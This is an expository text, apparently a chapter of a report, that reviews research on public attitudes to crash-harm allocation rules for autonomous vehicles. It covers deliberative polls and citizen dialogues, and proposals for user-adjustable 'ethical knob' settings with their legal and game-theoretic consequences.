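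If people favour the role they are given, researchers can ask them to choose as if they didn't know which of the people affected they would be. Huang, Greene and Bazerman published experiments on this approach, called veil-of-ignorance reasoning, in 2019. In a case about policy for autonomous vehicles, participants first said what they would want behind the veil, then answered an ordinary version of the dilemma. According to Mayer and colleagues, these participants were more likely than a control group to choose the option that saved more lives.

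The odds of survival explain the effect. Suppose a car can kill one passenger or five pedestrians, and a person is equally likely to be any of the six. Their chance of surviving is five in six if the car saves the pedestrians, one in six if it saves the passenger, and one in two if it tosses a coin. A self-interested person behind the veil would therefore choose to save the pedestrians over tossing a coin, yet many people choose the coin toss when researchers offer it.

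Veil-of-ignorance reasoning can't favor one rule over another when one passenger faces one pedestrian, because every rule gives the same one in two chance of surviving. The Düsseldorf students' answers also differed most by role in this case. The calculation assumes that everyone is as likely to be the passenger as the pedestrian. People who walk everywhere and cannot afford an automated vehicle know that they will nearly always be the pedestrian, and they could reasonably ask why a rule should be based on equal odds.

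### Simulated crashes and ordinary traffic

Researchers have also used simulators, because drawings of crashes are not frightening. Mayer and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Faulhaber and others in which people became more willing to sacrifice themselves as the number of lives they could save rose from one to five, but no more willing beyond five. If preferences level off like this, a formula that gave every additional life the same weight would not match them.

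In the same year, Kallioinen and colleagues published a virtual-reality study in which participants saw the danger from the viewpoint of a passenger or a pedestrian. Passengers were less willing than pedestrians to have the car drive off a cliff. In the first experiment, though, the two groups disagreed only when the passenger seemed likely to suffer serious harm. Both groups preferred to save the greater number of people. Mayer and colleagues found these results largely consistent with their own, although vivid danger could have made people much more self-protective than a drawing does.

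Cecchini, Dubljević and colleagues at North Carolina State University instead study moral judgement in realistic, low-stakes traffic scenarios. These are closer to how risk is distributed in everyday driving, where a car may cut someone off or pass a cyclist too closely without killing anyone. People can also judge them from experience, which hardly anyone can do for a choice between two deaths.

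### Objections to the machine itself

Some people who reject a car's decision may accept the same decision from a human driver. Mayer (2022), in *Autonome Fahrzeuge und moralische Dilemmas*, found that participants consistently judged a human driver's action more justifiable than the same action by an autonomous vehicle. Giving the vehicle human traits narrowed the gap.

Caro-Burnett and Kaneko (2021), in *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?*, found no such gap when people rated individual crashes. They asked 529 people, mostly students in seven countries, to give one to five stars to decisions a driver had already made. Decisions by an artificial intelligence (AI) scored 0.10 stars higher than human decisions, a difference that could be due to chance.

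When the researchers asked for a general opinion, participants rated the statement that it is acceptable for autonomous cars to make ethical decisions 0.80 stars lower than the same statement about experienced drivers. The gap fell to 0.38 stars when the researchers told participants to ignore what society thinks, and was 0.82 stars when they asked only for society's view.

Caro-Burnett and Kaneko conclude that people who answer the general question mostly report what they think others believe, though their estimate is imprecise. Regulators who poll the public on whether automated decisions are "acceptable" could therefore overestimate its doubts, because many people may have mild doubts themselves but assume that everyone else has strong ones.

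### Having a say in the decision

A government might also win acceptance for a rule by how it introduces it. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko tested this in a second experiment with 563 people in Bolivia, Japan, India and the United States. They randomly assigned participants to three groups, all of which rated crash decisions by an AI driver. The first group went straight to the ratings. The second voted in a mock referendum on whether AI should be allowed to make ethical decisions, and was always told afterwards that the proposal had passed. The third read that the government had already allowed this, and could either disagree or accept the judgement of the government's experts.

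The table shows how many stars higher or lower each group rated the AI compared with the group that went straight to the ratings. The last two rows include only participants who opposed the change and passed the researchers' checks for careless answers.

| Participants | Voted in the referendum | Learned of a government decision |
|---|---|---|
| All four countries | +0.05 | −0.04 |
| Japan and the United States | +0.28 | +0.05 |
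| Bolivia and India | −0.22 | −0.15 |
| Opponents in Japan and the United States | +0.17 | −0.28 |
| Opponents in Bolivia and India | −0.02 | −0.11 |

Voting made no clear difference across the whole sample. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko attribute the contrast between the two pairs of countries to the quality of their political institutions, since people who distrust their government may also distrust its referendums. But the comparison covers only four countries, which differ in many other ways. The published results also show no separate adjustment for how generously people in each country rate things in general, so part of the contrast may be unrelated to the vote.

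Comparing the two columns within a row avoids that problem. Opponents in Japan and the United States rated the AI almost half a star higher if they had voted and lost than if the government had simply decided. In Bolivia and India the difference was about a tenth of a star. The difference in Japan and the United States is the study's best evidence that people accept an unwelcome policy more readily when they had a say.

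Caro-Burnett and Kaneko's experiment is still weak evidence. They assigned people to the referendum at random, but participants chose whether to oppose the policy, and the two groups expressed opposition in different ways. Someone who would vote no in a referendum might still defer to government experts, so the opponents in the two groups may not be the same kind of people. The negative figure for opponents who had no vote was also statistically uncertain, except among those under 30. The margins of error were calculated from only four locations, which can make results look more certain than they are.

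The vote was also about whether AI should make ethical decisions at all, not whether a car should protect its passengers or the people outside it, and participants didn't have to live with the result. A citizen who loses a real referendum on a harm-allocation rule would encounter cars that follow the rule every day. Higher star ratings a few minutes after a mock vote don't show that this citizen would buy such a car or obey the law.

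### What hypothetical choices leave out

Participants face no real danger, but neither do legislators and car buyers, who also choose in advance. Participants' calm answers to a drawing therefore resemble those choices more than a driver's reflexes would. A bigger problem is that the answers have no consequences for the participants or anyone else.

Bodenschatz and colleagues tested whether people choose differently when real money is at stake. German students did a tedious task and earned about €8.70 on average. Some then had to choose whether one other person or two others would lose their earnings, or leave the choice to a random draw. Of the 52 students who faced imaginary losses, 35 percent chose the draw, compared with 46 percent of the 50 who faced real ones. The share who chose to take one person's money fell from 56 percent with imaginary losses to 48 percent with real ones. With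 such small groups, these differences could be due to chance. If the effect is real, surveys underestimate how many people would hesitate to choose a victim, although losing an hour's wages is very different from dying.

### Disagreements that shrink and disagreements that remain

People in different roles made more similar choices when they had more time to think. In the Danish experiment, some participants had less than five seconds for each decision and others had up to a minute. The table gives the share of choices that sacrificed the pedestrians.

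| Role | Under 5 seconds | Up to 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 32% | 43% |
| Observer | 39% | 50% |
| Passenger | 55% | 58% |

The gap between passengers and pedestrians narrowed from 23 to 15 points. When Frank and colleagues pooled their six online studies, answers differed clearly between the roles only among people who answered quickly. The online result is less certain because, in the studies that varied time pressure, the researchers excluded people who took too long under pressure or answered too fast without it. These exclusions removed a quarter of the sample in the first study, and may have left naturally quick people in one group and naturally slow people in the other.

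Raising the number of lives at stake had a less consistent effect. Among the Düsseldorf students, the difference between answers in the passenger and pedestrian roles fell by about half as the ratio of lives rose from one against one to ten against one, but it hardly changed in the older panel. Whether passengers and pedestrians would agree once enough lives are at stake therefore depends partly on which sample better represents the public.

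The disagreement between saving the larger group and giving everyone the same chance looks more durable. Bodenschatz and colleagues asked another 72 students to divide 100 points for morality among people who had made each possible choice in the money experiment. Half gave the most points to the person who left the loss to chance, and 46 percent gave the most to the person who took one student's earnings to spare two. Because these students had nothing to gain or lose and had all read the same instructions, neither misplaced self-interest nor a forced choice between victims can explain the split.

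## What citizens conclude after deliberating

The German students who disagreed about leaving a loss to chance had not heard one another's reasons. Discussion might have reduced their disagreement or entrenched it. To find out, researchers have to let people discuss the question and then ask them again.

### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in 1988. He now works at Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which runs these polls on many subjects. A transport ministry could commission one about the car with failed brakes.

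The organisers would start by drawing a random sample of several hundred citizens. They would probably pay people to attend, because otherwise car enthusiasts and people who already dislike driverless cars would be the most likely to come. Participants would answer a first survey before receiving any material. In it, the organisers might ask whether a driverless car should protect its passenger, protect the pedestrian or choose at random. They would also test participants' knowledge of facts such as how often brakes fail.

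Participants would then receive a briefing with arguments for and against each option. Advisers with opposing views, such as a carmaker and a pedestrians' association, would review the text and would all have to accept it as fair. Participants would then meet in groups of about ten, with a moderator who makes sure everyone gets to speak but offers no opinion. Each group would write questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another, and the panel would answer them in front of all the groups.

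The groups don't have to agree on a conclusion. At the end, each participant answers the first survey again in private, which makes it easier to disagree with the rest of the group. In the better designs, a control group from the same population takes the survey both times but gets no briefing and attends no discussion.

### What a change of opinion proves

In a hypothetical deliberative poll, support for protecting the pedestrian rises from 45 to 60 percent among participants. Over the same weeks, it rises from 45 to 50 percent in the control group, perhaps because of news that a robotaxi hit someone. The poll then accounts for ten of the fifteen points. Without a control group, the organisers would attribute all fifteen to the poll.

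Even those ten points are an effect of the whole event. The briefing may have caused most of the change, in which case the ministry could have achieved most of it by mailing everyone a leaflet. To separate the effect of reading from that of talking, researchers would need another group that read the briefing but never met. Totals also don't show how many people changed their minds. If half the participants support a rule both before and after the event, perhaps nobody switched, or perhaps a fifth of the participants switched in each direction.

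A change of opinion after deliberation doesn't prove that the later opinion is correct, since bad arguments can persuade people too. A ministry that adopted the participants' rule would also impose it on millions of people whose opinions probably still resemble those surveyed before the deliberation.

A poll in which opinions hardly changed after deliberation could be as useful as one that found a large shift, because it would suggest that the regulator faces persistent disagreement.

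### No poll on crash decisions so far

No deliberative poll appears to have asked a random sample who should bear the harm in an unavoidable crash. The projects in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* concern generative AI, AI agents and using AI to protect the integrity of information in Taiwan. Habla and colleagues asked Swedes about crash decisions, but in a survey without a briefing or discussion.

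Organisers of public dialogues on driverless vehicles have let people talk for a day or more about safety, jobs, personal data and public transport, but did not make crash decisions a topic. Participants sometimes came close to the subject unprompted. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes a workshop in Leicester where drivers listed what an automated vehicle must do to drive well. The list includes "manage moral decisions", between reading other drivers' body language and being considerate, with no indication of which decisions they meant.

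The closest evidence comes from related subjects. It can help a ministry predict whether people would converge in a poll on crashes, but not which rule they would choose.

### Stanford's deliberative polls on AI

The Stanford polls are closest in method. A Stanford lab, Meta and the consultancy Behavioural Insights Team ran a forum on generative AI with 1,545 participants (Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, *Science and Technology*). *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the forum's design and results.

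A second forum, in November 2025, covered AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that the forum had a representative sample of 503 people in India and the United States. The companies taking part were Meta, Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute announced a broader forum with more companies for 2026.

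A third poll is closer to a regulator's work. In October 2025, 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered proposals from Colorado's Consumer AI Act. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compares their answers with those of control groups. The act covers algorithms that make predictions or decisions. Like a harm-allocation rule, these algorithms can affect people who never chose to use them.

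A transport ministry could copy this design almost unchanged. The separate Colorado group is especially useful because it lets researchers test whether informed citizens of one state still differ from informed citizens elsewhere. If they don't, the case for regional variation weakens. But the ministry would need a bigger regional sample, because even in a perfectly random group of 52, a result near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

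None of these polls produced a figure on vehicles. A shift in opinion about chatbots would be a poor guide to opinions about crashes, since hardly anyone expects a chatbot to choose between two people's lives.

### Looser dialogues on driverless mobility

Missions Publiques, a Paris organisation that runs public consultations, held the first of its debates on driverless vehicles on 27 January 2018. *Moving on #2* (Mathieu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2019) reports that 361 people took part in five places in France. Seventy percent of them knew little or nothing about the subject. Participants received a magazine a few days beforehand and watched a video before each session.

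The organisers asked nearly fifty questions in one day, which left at most about ten minutes for each. The figures are also hard to interpret. Mathieu and colleagues report that 77 percent of participants would be ready to share a vehicle instead of owning one. But they explain that their percentages count responses and that people could give several answers to some questions, so a regulator cannot safely read such a figure as a share of citizens.

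A larger round of dialogues followed in 2019, with 945 people in 15 cities in North America, Europe and Asia. Chng, Kong and colleagues analysed them in *Engaging citizens in driverless mobility*. In every city, participants were optimistic about driverless mobility and trusted national governments most to lead its introduction. They trusted vehicles less as the level of automation rose, and they preferred driverless public transport to other uses of the technology.

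These events had briefings and small groups, like a deliberative poll, but were less structured. According to Missions Publiques' *Citizens’ debate on driverless vehicles*, the organisers left experts out so that participants could talk without fear of being judged. That may have helped shy people to speak, but it also left nobody to correct factual mistakes.

Practice varied between hosts. Transport for Greater Manchester's *Citizens' Conversation on Driverless Vehicles in Greater Manchester* describes an event in the same series on 19 October 2019 where participants did hear from people with differing views. The organisers chose 57 residents by sortition (random selection), aiming to match the local population. Participants discussed their daily travel, trust in automation, possible transport systems, who should govern the technology and which projects the city should test.

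The governance session comes closest to addressing who should write a harm-allocation rule. Tables of five or six people matched six kinds of decision-maker with six issues, including justice and equity. On that issue, most tables named national government, and most also named local government. Participants trusted industry and insurance companies less. They were considering fair access to transport as much as fair treatment in traffic, so this only indirectly supports having government rather than manufacturers write the rule.

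A day is short for a subject most participants have barely considered. Traverse's *CAV public acceptability dialogue* describes an earlier British exercise in which more than 150 people in five places each attended three workshops between October and December 2018. They had weeks to reconsider what they had heard, although they could also pick up opinions from the news between workshops.

### The British workshops on safety

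The Department for Transport's six workshops are the best source of before-and-after figures on automated vehicles. The department had to decide how safe the vehicles should be, and wanted to know what people thought of using a careful and competent driver as the benchmark. Its contractors held separate workshops for drivers and non-drivers in Leicester, in the small city of Stirling, and in and around the Norfolk village of Acle, with 84 participants in total.

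Participants watched a video, questioned an expert, looked at casualty statistics and judged a series of driving scenarios. They completed an online survey before and after. The table gives their answers to the two questions about the standard, rounded to whole percentages.

| Question | Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for judging the safety of automated vehicles? | Yes | 38% | 73% |
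| | Not sure | 45% | 17% |
| | No | 17% | 11% |
| Can the standard apply to both human drivers and automated vehicles? | Agree | 55% | 89% |
| | Neither | 32% | 6% |
| | Disagree | 14% | 5% |

These shifts are too large to come from a few people changing their answers. But the contractors did not draw a random sample and describe no control group, so the workshops were not a deliberative poll. The department warns that the surveys do not represent the UK population. Without a control group, the figures also cannot show how much opinion would have moved if people had answered the same questions twice without deliberating in between.

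### Agreement came mostly from the undecided

On the first question, yes answers rose from 33 to 61, unsure answers fell from 39 to 14, and no answers fell from 15 to 9. Three fewer people answered the second survey. The published totals don't show how individuals changed their answers, but the simplest explanation is that the workshops helped undecided people form a view and converted few opponents.

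This matters for crash decisions because so many people are undecided about them. In Pew Research Center's survey, protecting passengers led protecting people outside the car by 22 points, but 41 percent of Americans were unsure. If deliberation left the same fraction of the unsure group undecided as in Britain, about 26 percent of the sample would move from unsure to taking a side. Passengers would still lead unless nearly all of these people chose those outside the car. The calculation assumes that people who already have a view keep it, which a real poll might disprove.

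The British participants also agreed less than the table suggests. They accepted the standard only once they understood it to be higher than an average driver's, which the organisers illustrated with a graph of driving quality. Even then, some people in Stirling equated it with the best 5 percent of drivers, while another thought that half of all drivers met it. One participant complained of "15 different opinions about what it means". A poll on crashes could produce the same kind of agreement if it asked whether a car should "minimise harm", since people who want to save the most lives and people who want to put pedestrians first could both say yes.

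Each table of participants in Manchester had to agree on its answers, which a deliberative poll does not require. Five of the ten tables chose public transport as the best use of driverless vehicles, and 45 of the 57 participants rated it desirable when they voted individually. They were more divided over which project the city should test, and only four tables made the most popular option their first choice. Some participants said it had been hard to find proposals that everyone at their table could accept.

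### What remained in dispute

The workshops better support the claim that deliberation clarifies disagreement. Most British drivers thought that most people on the road were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. When the organisers presented national figures for deaths and serious injuries, the discussion mainly reinforced what participants already believed. People with a good opinion of drivers thought the numbers were proportionate to the amount of driving, while those with a poor opinion thought they were high.

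Once both sides had the same statistics, their remaining disagreement was about how many injuries a society should tolerate in exchange for mobility. More data will not settle that question. Regulators face it too when they decide how much risk a car may impose on a cyclist to get its passenger somewhere sooner.

Several non-drivers in the rural workshop first said that human drivers were careful and competent, but reversed their answer after seeing the statistics and recalling how often they heard of crashes on a nearby main road. The department concludes that deliberation created a broad consensus that human driving poses a significant safety risk. This consensus is compatible with the dispute over whether most drivers meet the standard, because a person can think most drivers are careful and still want fewer deaths.

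However, drivers and non-drivers met separately, so the people with the most different experience of traffic never heard each other's reasons. Meeting separately may have helped non-drivers speak freely, but it could not show whether the two groups would come to agree. To test whether discussion reduces the self-interest found in the Düsseldorf experiments, a poll on crash decisions would need to mix regular pedestrians and cyclists with people who expect to be passengers.

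Participants in Manchester generally wanted fewer accidents, less pollution and cheaper, quicker travel, and much of their disagreement was about whether driverless vehicles would deliver these things. "Safety" was a common answer when they were asked about their hopes and also about their fears. Evidence from vehicles on the road could eventually resolve some of this disagreement. Participants broadly agreed about public transport, but for different reasons and with different conditions. Some cared most about access, some about the environment, and others considered it an affordable first step towards private driverless cars.

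Most of this evidence comes from facilitators' accounts. Transport for Greater Manchester says it chose quotations to illustrate the range of views, so they don't show how many people held each one. A deliberative poll could measure these views more reliably by asking about facts and values separately. On crash decisions, it could ask participants three questions: how many deaths they expect a rule to prevent, whether passengers accept extra risk by getting into the vehicle, and whether the number of people should decide the matter at all.

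### Whether losing becomes more acceptable

None of these exercises tested whether deliberating makes people more willing to accept a decision they opposed. About 90 percent of the Manchester participants had a positive experience, but the event had no binding vote. In Britain, nine people still rejected the standard after the workshops, and the published survey results don't show whether they would accept vehicles approved under it.

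The closest evidence is the mock referendum that seemed to soften opposition in Japan and the United States, but its voters had not discussed the question with anyone. Deliberation might strengthen this effect, because losers would know the winners' reasons, or weaken it, if people became more confident in their own arguments.

Another difficulty is that nearly everyone who lives under a rule will have missed the discussion behind it. France's citizens' convention on climate change produced consensus among its participants but won little support from the broader public. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* argues that media coverage, and advocates who repeat the participants' reasons, can carry a representative group's conclusions to a wider audience. This seems plausible for a tax or a speed limit. It would be harder for a rule that allows a car to kill its own passenger, because a headline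 about the rule would reach far more people than the reasons for it.

### Objections to relying on deliberation

Organisers can steer an outcome through what they present and how. In Britain, the department regards the careful and competent driver as better than average. Its contractors showed participants a graph that placed the standard above average, and support rose. The department then cited this support in *Automated vehicles* (2026), its public consultation on the standard. Participants did need to know how the government intended to use the phrase, because a vote based on a misunderstanding would have been worthless. But the graph could not prove that officials would hold vehicles to such a high standard in practice.

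Presentation may also explain part of the international results. Chng and colleagues suspect that people trusted higher levels of automation less because organisers presented the levels as a staircase, which made each step look harder and more dangerous than the last. In a poll on crash decisions, a briefing that opened with failed brakes would probably focus participants on dramatic choices between victims, while one that opened with lane position would focus them on small risks. Researchers could test this by giving randomly chosen groups different briefings. If the groups reached different conclusions, the ministry would learn not to rely on any one of them.

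Some effects of deliberation last, though sceptics can also object that opinions move too little to justify the expense, or soon drift back. In America in One Room, an experiment in which more than 500 randomly selected US voters spent a weekend discussing five national issues, researchers still found significant differences in voting intentions and actual votes a year later. Participants would keep hearing about those issues afterwards, but few people get regular reminders of crash decisions, so the effect of a single weekend on that topic might fade faster.

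Direct experience might change opinions more than discussion does. An earlier Department for Transport study combined deliberation and surveys with trials of self-driving vehicles. Researchers could let participants feel how close a car passes to a cyclist, but they couldn't safely let them experience brake failure.

Another concern is that a company sponsoring a forum can influence which questions are asked. One of the two guiding questions for the AI agents forum was where users see the most value in agents, which is useful to a company designing products. A carmaker sponsoring a poll on crashes might likewise ask what its customers would value and overlook pedestrians. A technical paper by Malkin and Alnemr, summarised by The Living Library, examines who commissions large technology companies' deliberative projects and why.

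The driverless mobility debates also had commercial partners, including the aircraft maker Airbus, the insurer Allianz and the public transport operator Keolis. Keolis had an interest in the participants' favourite option, driverless public transport. But participants also said they trusted national governments most to lead, an answer the companies had little reason to want. The hosts of the four US forums had less commercial interest in the outcome. *Our Driverless Futures*, from CSPO, a policy research centre at Arizona State University, lists them as a science museum, two university programmes and a regional transport council.

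Stanford's control over the method gives the AI forums some protection against sponsor influence, and sponsors who want credible results have a reason not to interfere. A ministry could go further by paying for the poll itself and letting groups for pedestrians, cyclists and disabled people help write the questions. British participants would probably have approved, since none of them suggested that private companies should set the safety standard. Thirty-five of the 84 chose independent certification or audits as the evidence of safety they would trust most.

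Finally, governments can ignore the results. Parliament had already written the careful and competent standard into law in 2024, so the British participants could influence how officials explained it or argue for a higher one, but could not remove it. Several argued for a higher one, but in June 2026 the department proposed a level of safety equivalent to that of careful and competent drivers, the lowest the law allows. It said that nobody had defined a higher standard, that the draft UN rules also used the careful and competent standard, and that a stricter test could delay vehicles that would save lives.

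The department also declined a workshop participant's suggestion of a numerical target, because too few automated vehicles drive on British roads to provide the data. The workshops had more influence on the form of the draft. Participants, like most respondents to an earlier call for written evidence, described good driving in terms of behaviour such as anticipating hazards, and the department built its principles around behaviour. The principle that comes closest to addressing how harm should be allocated is that vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. The department had already proposed a similar principle in the call for evidence.

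Making a deliberative poll binding would solve this problem but create a worse one. A few hundred unelected people would decide whom a car may endanger, and citizens who disagreed could not vote them out. A government could instead promise in advance to reply publicly to each conclusion and explain any departure from it.

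## Letting users choose the setting: arguments for and against

A government that cannot find a rule for allocating harm that its citizens accept could leave the choice to the people who own and ride in the cars. Much of the debate about this option centers on *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published in *Science* in 2016. Participants in the study wanted cars to save the most lives but preferred to buy ones that protected their passengers. They also opposed a law requiring cars to save the most lives. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints the paper with annotations.

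### What people approve of and what they would buy

Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online studies with 1,928 US residents between June and November 2015. They paid participants 25 cents each and recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, so the samples do not represent the US population.

The 76 percent majority for saving the most lives comes from the first study, in which 182 people compared killing one passenger with killing ten pedestrians. In the second study, 451 people considered saving between one and 100 pedestrians, and only 23 percent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one. Approval fell but did not disappear when the 259 people in the third study imagined a relative in the car with them.

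People were reluctant to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more lives. In the third study, participants rated how likely they were to buy each type of car on a scale from 1 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers even if 10 or 20 pedestrians died, and 19 for one that would sacrifice the participant and a family member. In the fourth study, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The one that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as software for other people's cars, but 33 as software for a car they might buy.

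Bonnefon and colleagues call this temptation to free-ride a social dilemma. The usual remedy is a law, but among the 376 people in the fifth study, average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the sixth study, 393 people rated their likelihood of buying an automated car, and the median was 59 out of 100 without such a law and 21 with it. The researchers therefore worry that a mandate could delay the adoption of safer cars and increase deaths overall.

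The drop from 59 to 21 is large, but participants gave those ratings just after imagining their own death in the car. A buyer in a showroom would also think about price, comfort and not having to drive. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that they measured opinion at the very start of a new public issue and that it may change. They also compared a mandate only with the absence of regulation, so they did not learn whether people would welcome a user setting.

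Later evidence on adoption is limited. *Let the Driver off the Hook?* (Kuhn, Reit and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 33 people from a German university sat through an eight-minute simulated drive and then considered a crash in which the car could kill them, an elderly person or a child. Their reported well-being and intention to use such a car varied with the outcome. The sample is much too small to estimate how many buyers any rule would put off.

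### The argument from personal autonomy

The philosopher Jason Millar defended user settings before the *Science* paper appeared. In his example, a car is about to enter a narrow mountain tunnel when a child trips and falls in the road. The car can hit the child or swerve into the rock and kill its only occupant. Millar compares the choice to an end-of-life decision in a hospital. Doctors may think a dying patient should accept resuscitation, but they leave the decision to the patient, and medical ethicists condemn forced treatment as paternalistic.

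In IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015), Millar develops the comparison through the idea of a moral proxy, someone who makes a moral decision on another person's behalf. If Google's engineers program the car to protect Steve, the car acts as Google's proxy. Steve may believe he ought to risk his life for a child, and the car would then override his conscience. Millar considers this paternalistic even if Google chooses what Steve would have chosen, because Steve, not Google, faces the risk of death.

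Millar also argues that an unexplained default would not count as informed consent, so designers should make users activate such settings explicitly. Millar's *An ethical dilemma* (Robohub, 2014) proposes that designers consult users only when a question is serious enough, since endless questions would hold back a technology that could reduce crashes overall.

The argument gives Steve a better claim to decide than Google. Autonomy is a good reason to let him sacrifice himself, but a poor reason to let him sacrifice the child, whose life is equally at risk. A patient who refuses resuscitation gives up only their own life, and no hospital would let one patient decline treatment on behalf of another.

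### The ethical knob

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) offers the most detailed design for a user setting, a knob with three basic positions. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save people outside. In egoistic mode, it always saves its passengers. In impartial mode, it counts all lives equally and minimises deaths, using a default or a random draw when the numbers are equal. If the passengers are in no danger, the setting has no effect and the car minimises deaths.

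Real crashes involve probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous version of the setting. The user gives the passenger's life a weight between 0 and 1, and the remainder goes to the life of a person outside the vehicle. The software multiplies each person's weight by their chance of dying and chooses the action with the lower result.

Suppose the passenger's weight is 0.6 and the pedestrian's is 0.4. Swerving has a 50 percent chance of killing the passenger, and continuing has a 90 percent chance of killing the pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and continuing scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves because that score is lower. If continuing had a 70 percent chance of killing the pedestrian, it would score 0.28 and the car would continue. An impartial car would still swerve, because 50 percent is less than 70 percent.

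Under the same formula, passenger protection quickly becomes extreme. The table gives the largest risk the car would impose on its passenger to avoid certainly killing one pedestrian.

| Weight of passenger's life | Weight of pedestrian's life | Largest risk the passenger bears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | Anything short of certain death |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 67% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 5% |
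| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1% |

A car set to 0.95 would kill a pedestrian rather than expose its passenger to a 10 percent chance of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law should accept this, but leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow.

Unlike the three-position knob, the continuous one could also control how a car distributes risk in everyday driving. When a car passes a cyclist on a narrow road, moving over reduces the risk to the cyclist but increases the risk of meeting oncoming traffic. The knob's weights could determine how far the car moves over. Some cars already have driving-style settings that let owners choose how assertively the car drives. A continuous knob used in everyday driving would affect people outside the car on every trip, so the case for limiting it would be stronger than for a setting that applied only when the brakes failed.

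### How the knob changes liability

Contissa and colleagues think a knob would solve a problem in criminal law. Many countries recognise a defence of necessity for people who break the law to escape serious physical danger. The danger must be present, the person must not have caused it or had another way out, and the act must be proportionate. A human driver who stays on course and kills several pedestrians could use this defence if swerving would have killed the driver.

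A programmer is not in the car, and many legal systems are reluctant to excuse someone who kills one innocent person to save another. Contissa and colleagues doubt that any jurisdiction would let a programmer decide in advance to kill several pedestrians to save one passenger. Owners who choose the setting themselves might regain the defence available to a driver, because their own lives are at stake. The manufacturer would mostly have the same obligations as the maker of an ordinary car, which could help bring automated cars to market.

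Oddly, the same car could then kill the same pedestrians, and the law would condemn the decision if an engineer had made it but excuse it if the owner had. The defence of necessity also fits awkwardly because an owner who selects egoistic mode in the driveway is not yet in danger. Contissa and colleagues accept that choosing in advance removes another common excuse, that a driver who fails to swerve only lets people die, but they do not fully explain why it should leave the necessity defence intact.

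In *Here's a Terrible Idea*, the philosopher Patrick Lin (2014) draws the opposite conclusion from the timing of the choice. He argues that if owners foresee that their setting will direct harm at others, the harm is in an important sense premeditated, and premeditation separates murder from manslaughter. The comparison with murder goes too far for most owners, who would hope the setting never mattered. But it is a fair reply to anyone who thinks courts would treat a considered choice like a reflex.

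### A prisoner's dilemma among owners

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that user settings would harm even the people who used them. They expected owners to end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by being selfish whatever the others do, but all would do better if nobody were selfish. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could happen. Each figure is one owner's risk of dying in a year, per million.

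| The owner's own setting | All other cars minimise harm | All other cars protect their owners |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise harm | 4 | 7 |
| Protect the owner | 3 | 6 |

When all the other cars minimise harm, an owner who switches to self-protection cuts their yearly risk of death from 4 in a million to 3. When the other cars protect their owners, the same switch cuts it from 7 to 6. Either way, every owner has a reason to choose self-protection. But when they all do, each faces a risk of 6 in a million instead of 4, so among ten million owners, 60 would die each year instead of 40.

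Appeals to conscience would probably not work for long if owners could choose their own settings. According to Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gogoll and Müller expect well-meaning owners to realise that selfish ones are taking advantage of them, and to switch to selfish settings themselves. They propose a uniform mandate that binds manufacturers directly, with the maxim "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

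The dilemma would disappear if a lone self-protector faced a risk of 5 instead of 3, perhaps because its evasive manoeuvres surprised the other cars and caused extra crashes. An owner surrounded by cars that minimise harm would then be safer doing the same, with a risk of 4 instead of 5, so universal harm minimisation could last without a mandate. Something would still have to start it, because an owner surrounded by self-protecting cars would be safer joining them, with a risk of 6 instead of 7. A government might do so by making harm minimisation the default and letting owners change it.

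Nobody appears to have measured which set of numbers is closer to reality. Gogoll and Müller support their numbers with an example, outlined in Pan's *Autonomous cars* (2022), in which one car carries one person, another carries two, and only one car's occupants can survive. A mandate to minimise harm always results in one death. If each car protects its own occupants, and either car is equally likely to determine the outcome, the average is 1.5 deaths. A person with an equal chance of being any of the three has a one in three chance of dying under the mandate and a one in two chance under selfish settings.

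Like veil-of-ignorance reasoning, this argument depends on everyone having equal odds of being in each position. A commuter who always drives alone would die every time under the mandate but only half the time under selfish settings.

The prediction that well-meaning owners would switch is also uncertain. A difference of one death per million a year is too small for an owner to notice, so people who chose to minimise harm might never feel exploited. In Frank and colleagues' first study, about two-thirds of the Americans who imagined being the passenger chose to die rather than kill one pedestrian. If they meant it, many owners would keep the harm-minimising setting despite the incentive shown in the table, though the purchase ratings in the *Science* studies suggest that many others would switch.

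### Setting lives saved against cars not bought

Everyone in the game already rides in an automated car, but Bonnefon and colleagues worry that some people might refuse to. The same invented numbers can be used to work out how many refusals would cancel out a mandate's benefit. Suppose the owner of an ordinary car faces a yearly risk of 40 per million. If users could choose the setting and everyone chose self-protection, each owner's risk would be 6 per million. A mandate would cut that to 4, but each person who kept an ordinary car because of the mandate would face 40 instead of 4.

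The mandate would then save lives only if fewer than about one in eighteen owners refused, since 2 divided by 36 is roughly 0.056. The real threshold would be lower, because people who keep driving themselves also endanger others. But many buyers who objected to a mandate might only delay their purchase until they had seen the cars in use, and the added risk from the delay would end when they bought one.

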